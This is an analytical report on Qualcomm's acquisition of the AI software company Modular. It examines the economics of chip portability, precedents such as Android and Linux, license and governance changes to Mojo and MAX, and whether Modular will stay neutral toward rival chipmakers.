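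In one possible outcome, Nvidia wins 70 percent of the ten, Qualcomm 5 percent and the others 25 percent:

| | Nvidia | Qualcomm | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workloads before | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| Up for choice | 8 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Won from the ten | 7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Workloads after | 79 | 1.4 | 19.6 |

Qualcomm's business grows by 40 percent even though it wins only 5 percent of the workloads on offer. A company gains whenever its share of those workloads exceeds its share of the whole market. That is easy for an entrant with 1 percent of the market and hard for a leader with 80 percent, so Nvidia has little reason to make its own software portable.

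Portability also has disadvantages for Qualcomm. The other makers gain 0.6 workloads, compared with Qualcomm's 0.4, without paying for Modular's work. Customers who can leave easily can also bargain for lower prices. Going from 1 workload to 1.4 raises Qualcomm's total profit only if its profit per workload falls by less than 29 percent.

Qualcomm would do best if customers could move to its chips easily but not away from them. At Qualcomm's present size, stopping customers from leaving would save it only 0.1 workloads in this example, which is hardly enough to justify losing other chipmakers' trust. If Qualcomm had 30 workloads, it would save 3 and be much more tempted. Even if Qualcomm reaches its target of more than 5 percent of the data-center market, it should still gain more from portability than it loses.

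Qualcomm and MediaTek are the two largest suppliers of processors for Android phones. If Modular's software made AI features run equally well on MediaTek's NPUs, phone makers would have one less reason to pay for Snapdragon. Modular's August list of supported chips didn't include a MediaTek NPU, but this isn't a sign of bias, because support for Snapdragon's NPU was also unfinished. Once Snapdragon support is ready, MediaTek will be a harder test of Qualcomm's neutrality than AMD or Nvidia.

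### Making the software cheap and common

Economists call products that people use together complements. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. Suppose a customer will pay at most $10,000 for an accelerator and the software to run it. The chipmaker can charge up to $10,000 if the software is free, but only $8,000 if a software company charges $2,000 for it. A chipmaker therefore has a reason to give software away, or to help someone else do so.

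Peddie (2026), in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA*, similarly argues that Qualcomm was never going to earn back its money from compiler licenses, so it lost nothing on licensing by opening the compiler and gave Mojo a chance to spread into other companies' software. If Mojo spreads widely enough, chipmakers will have to compete on price, speed and power use, where Qualcomm thinks it can win.

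Giving Modular's software away won't by itself sell Qualcomm's chips, though. Nvidia's CUDA is also free, but it works only on Nvidia's chips, so every program written for it adds to demand for Nvidia's hardware. Modular's software adds to demand for every maker's accelerators, so Qualcomm profits only if its own are good enough to win some of that demand.

### Android and Linux

At the investor day, according to Qualcomm's transcript, Amon compared Modular with Android and Linux and said the company was betting that "open horizontal systems will win". Both did win, but companies had different reasons to trust them:

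| | Android | Linux | Modular's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Google | Nobody owns all of it | Qualcomm |
| Main source of money | Google's advertising and app store | Many companies, which pay their own staff to work on it | Qualcomm's chip and patent business |
| Does the owner compete with companies that use it? | Hardly at first, later with its own phones | There is no single owner | Yes, from the start |
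| Who decides what goes in | Google | Linus Torvalds and other maintainers, from many companies | Modular |

Google bought the start-up behind Android in 2005 and offered the operating system to phone makers for free. Google earned its money from advertising, so a Samsung phone was worth about as much to it as any other. In 2007, more than 30 companies, including Qualcomm, joined an alliance to support Android. They had a strong reason to join, because Apple had just released the iPhone and wouldn't license its software to anyone.

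But Google kept control of Android by making phone makers that wanted its app store agree not to sell devices with incompatible versions. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly over those contracts. Google also tested its partners' trust in 2012, when it bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility. It promised to treat Motorola like any other customer, then agreed to sell the phone business less than two years later. Qualcomm can't remove its own conflict of interest that way, because selling chips is its main business.

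Linux earned trust differently. Its license requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the modified code, so a company could contribute without worrying about a competitor selling a closed version of its work. Thousands of people and companies hold the copyright to different parts, so no single person or company can buy Linux or change its license. Modular's software has neither protection. Under Mojo's license, Nvidia could improve the compiler for its own GPUs and keep the improvements secret.

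Symbian, an operating system that several phone makers shared before Android existed, is a less encouraging comparison. Nokia, the largest of them, bought out the other owners in 2008 and handed the software to a foundation in which its rivals had seats. Samsung and Sony Ericsson still abandoned it in 2010, mainly because Android was better. This suggests that open code and shared governance can't save a platform that falls behind, though it doesn't prove that rivals will always reject a competitor's platform.

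Modular's website describes its planned industry alliance as "LLVM, but for AI", a reference to Lattner's earlier compiler toolkit. LLVM is probably the most encouraging precedent. Apple hired Lattner in 2005 and paid for much of the early work, yet Google, Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm all came to rely on the result. But Apple, unlike Qualcomm, wasn't selling chips to other companies, and LLVM accepted outside contributions long before most of those companies depended on it.

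### How neutrality could fail

Mueller, the analyst at Constellation Research, approved of the purchase but saw a risk in it. He said it would be "key" for Modular to keep working across platforms even though Qualcomm now sells its own inference chips. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) calls Modular's dependence on one wealthy parent its weakest point, because other chipmakers haven't had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality.

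When Nvidia agreed to buy Arm in 2020, Qualcomm made a similar argument to regulators, according to press reports. It said Nvidia could become a gatekeeper and withhold Arm's technology from rivals. Arm licenses processor designs to most of the chip industry, and Nvidia had promised to keep licensing them to everyone. Regulators opposed the purchase, and Nvidia gave it up in 2022. Other chipmakers depend far less on Modular than they did on Arm, so Qualcomm could do them less harm. They can also stop using Modular more easily, which gives Qualcomm a stronger reason to treat them fairly.

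Qualcomm could favor its own chips without dropping support for AMD's, for example by having Modular's engineers tune popular new models for Qualcomm's chips first. Reyes and colleagues describe engineers from Modular and Qualcomm working "side by side" and designing features together, which a competitor may not be able to arrange. Suppose Modular's kernels reach 90 percent of the maximum speed of Qualcomm's chip and 70 percent of AMD's. AMD's chip would then need a maximum speed 29 percent higher than Qualcomm's just to match it in practice, even though Modular supported both.

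The same work could help Qualcomm's rivals. Reyes and colleagues say the team is redesigning the interface between MAX and the chip so that other hardware companies can use it more easily. Some of what they learned from the Cloud AI 100 Ultra should apply to other non-GPU accelerators.

Rivals might also withhold the technical documents and early hardware that Modular needs months before a chip's launch to have software ready on the day. AMD may not want to show an unfinished accelerator to a competitor's subsidiary, even under a confidentiality agreement. If AMD waits until launch and Modular then needs three months to support the chip, MAX will be of little use to the first customers. AMD could avoid this delay by writing the code itself and releasing it with the chip, but only if Modular accepts large outside contributions.

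A customer that runs MAX on AMD's GPUs relies on Qualcomm to keep paying engineers to make MAX work well on a competitor's chips. The customer can protect itself by keeping vLLM ready as a replacement, but then it has to maintain two sets of serving software, which is much of the work MAX was supposed to save.

Some developers were uneasy as soon as they heard about the deal. In *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, a post on Modular's user forum, Kausch wrote that Qualcomm hadn't had a "pro open-source image" and hoped that hobbyists and tiny start-ups would still get the software for free. Modular replied that it would still open-source Mojo that year but couldn't answer the other questions yet.

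### What the companies promised

When the purchase closed, Qualcomm said Modular's commitment to an open ecosystem would continue, with "leading performance" on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom silicon. It didn't mention competitors by name or by type. Modular was more specific at its August conference, where it promised to keep supporting and optimizing for hardware that competes directly with Qualcomm's.

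Neither company said how long support for rival chips would last, how many engineers would work on it or how soon new chips would get it. Qualcomm could therefore reduce that support a great deal without clearly breaking its promises. The promises still have some value, because breaking them openly would hurt Qualcomm's reputation with the developers it paid $3.1 billion to reach.

Open source, open governance and support for rival chips are separate things, and people often treat them as one. Modular supported AMD's GPUs for about a year while the Mojo compiler was still secret. It could also publish all its code and refuse every change that AMD proposed. By late October 2026, Mojo and MAX had reached this point:

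| | Mojo | MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open source | Public, with some parts open source and the rest under Modular's own license |
| Changes from outsiders | Accepted for the standard library, planned for the compiler | Starting with bug fixes |
| Final decisions | Modular | Modular |
| GPUs from other makers | Nvidia, AMD and Apple | Nvidia, AMD and some models on Apple |

### The licenses

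Modular released the Mojo compiler and its tools as open source on 18 August 2026, three weeks after the purchase closed. Their Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell the software, even in competition with Modular. It also gives users the right to any of the contributors' patents that the code needs. That protection is more valuable than usual because patent licensing is one of Qualcomm's main businesses.

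Mojo's open-source release is weaker evidence of Qualcomm's intentions than its timing suggests. Willison (2026), in *Mojo🔥 is now open source*, notes that Modular had been promising it since May 2023. ABI Research's *Dragonfly Roadmap Plus Modular Acquisition Dominate Investor Day* (2026) points out that the plan to release it in the second half of 2026 came before the deal. Qualcomm still deserves some credit, since it could have delayed or canceled the release. Modular could put future versions under a stricter license, but anyone could keep using and developing the version it has already published.

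Modular's changes to MAX's license helped rival chipmakers more directly. Under the old terms, which Modular (2026) last revised in March, companies could use MAX commercially on any number of Nvidia GPUs and Intel-compatible or Arm CPUs, but needed a separate agreement to use more than eight other accelerators in total. AI servers often hold eight GPUs, so a company could fill one server with AMD's GPUs but had to contact Modular before adding a second. A company developing its own chip needed Modular's written permission to run applications on it, and Modular could refuse for any reason.

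Modular removed the device limits in August, which benefits AMD as much as Qualcomm. Qualcomm had its own reason to want the change, since its accelerators would have fallen under the same limit as AMD's. Kausch had already pointed out on the forum that special terms for chips other than Nvidia's would look "weird" once Modular supported Qualcomm.

Modular published MAX code in October under a new license that lets companies modify MAX and sell products built on it without paying fees. Modular calls this code "source available" rather than open source. "Source available" usually means that anyone can read the code but the owner keeps some control over its use.

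Modular's *MAX is now source available and open to everyone* explains that the company wants to prevent fragmentation, in which each chipmaker develops its own incompatible version. The worry is reasonable, because before MLIR, AI compilers had split into separate groups that kept reinventing the same ideas for different hardware, according to Lattner's history of MLIR on Modular's website. But Google gave the same reason for its Android contracts, which also protected its own position.

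The right to fork the software, or make a separate version of it, is also a rival's best protection. If Modular stopped improving its software for AMD's GPUs, AMD could fork the Mojo compiler and the open-source kernels and continue the work itself. AMD could fork the rest of MAX only if the license allowed it, and Modular expects to keep changing its approach as the technology matures. A fork would also be expensive because AMD would have to hire compiler engineers who know Mojo, and many of the best ones work for Qualcomm.

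### Who decides

Modular still controls what goes into Mojo and MAX. Outsiders have been able to contribute to Mojo's standard library, its collection of ready-made code, since 2024. In August, Modular wasn't ready to accept outside changes to the compiler but hoped to start by the end of 2026, according to its own *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026). It wants to be careful partly because AI tools now make it easy to produce code, and someone has to review every submission.

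Accepting contributions wouldn't make Modular's governance open, because the company could still decide which ones to use. Suppose AMD submits a change that makes its GPUs 10 percent faster but requires Modular to rewrite part of its code for Qualcomm's accelerators. Modular's managers, who work for Qualcomm, would have to decide whether the speedup justified the rewrite. A committee with members from several companies might decide differently, or would at least have to explain its decision to AMD.

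Peddie wonders why Qualcomm didn't hand the software to the Khronos Group, the consortium behind OpenCL. Modular would probably answer that committees are slow. It says small, close-knit teams design languages best, and OpenCL supports that view, since it fell behind the hardware while the consortium's members negotiated. NAND Research makes a similar comparison with oneAPI, which an industry group now runs. Modular can move faster than such a group, but its users depend on Qualcomm's continued investment and neutrality.

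Modular's proposed compromise is an alliance of chipmakers, model providers, cloud companies and data-center operators. It said in August that partners would have a direct role in adapting MAX to their hardware and would help "shape" the platform's future. In October it said it planned to launch the alliance within a few months. Modular didn't explain in either announcement whether members would vote, who would settle disputes or whether Qualcomm could overrule the others. If members can only give advice, the alliance will be useful for engineering but won't do much to protect them from Qualcomm.

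### Support for Nvidia and AMD since July

Modular has continued to ship improvements for other makers' chips. Its Modular release notes from August list several, with speed gains measured by the company:

- AMD's GPUs can run a compressed version of Kimi K2.7 Code, a large programming model.
- Ideogram 4, which generates images, runs about 24 percent faster on AMD's MI355 when it uses the chip's 8-bit arithmetic.
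- Apple's M5 generates tokens 41 to 81 percent faster with Nemotron-H, a family of models from Nvidia.

Modular published these notes within weeks of the purchase, so its engineers must have done much of the work before Qualcomm owned the company. The notes show that Qualcomm didn't halt work on rival chips, but it will take another year or so of releases to show whether Qualcomm funds that work as generously as Modular did.

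In August, Modular Cloud's production work still ran only on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, so neglecting those chips would hurt Modular's own service. Modular will depend on them less as it moves more of the service to Qualcomm's accelerators, and Qualcomm has an interest in that move.

Some of Qualcomm's rivals are willing to appear publicly with Modular. AMD took part in the conference, which NAND Research considers an important sign because AMD competes with Qualcomm in both PC and data-center processors. Sid Sheth, who runs the inference-chip start-up d-Matrix, called its partnership with Modular "a natural fit". But appearing at a conference requires little commitment from AMD, which still develops its own software, ROCm, and can drop Modular at any time. Giving Modular an unreleased GPU would be a much stronger sign of trust.

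Outsiders can check for favoritism by comparing how soon MAX runs well on new chips from Qualcomm and from its rivals. In 2025, when Modular was still independent, its engineers got MAX running on AMD's MI355X within weeks. If MAX takes many months to run well on AMD's next GPU but runs well on Qualcomm's AI250 at launch, either Modular is putting Qualcomm first or AMD has stopped sharing its plans with Modular. Either would hurt customers who want to use both companies' chips.
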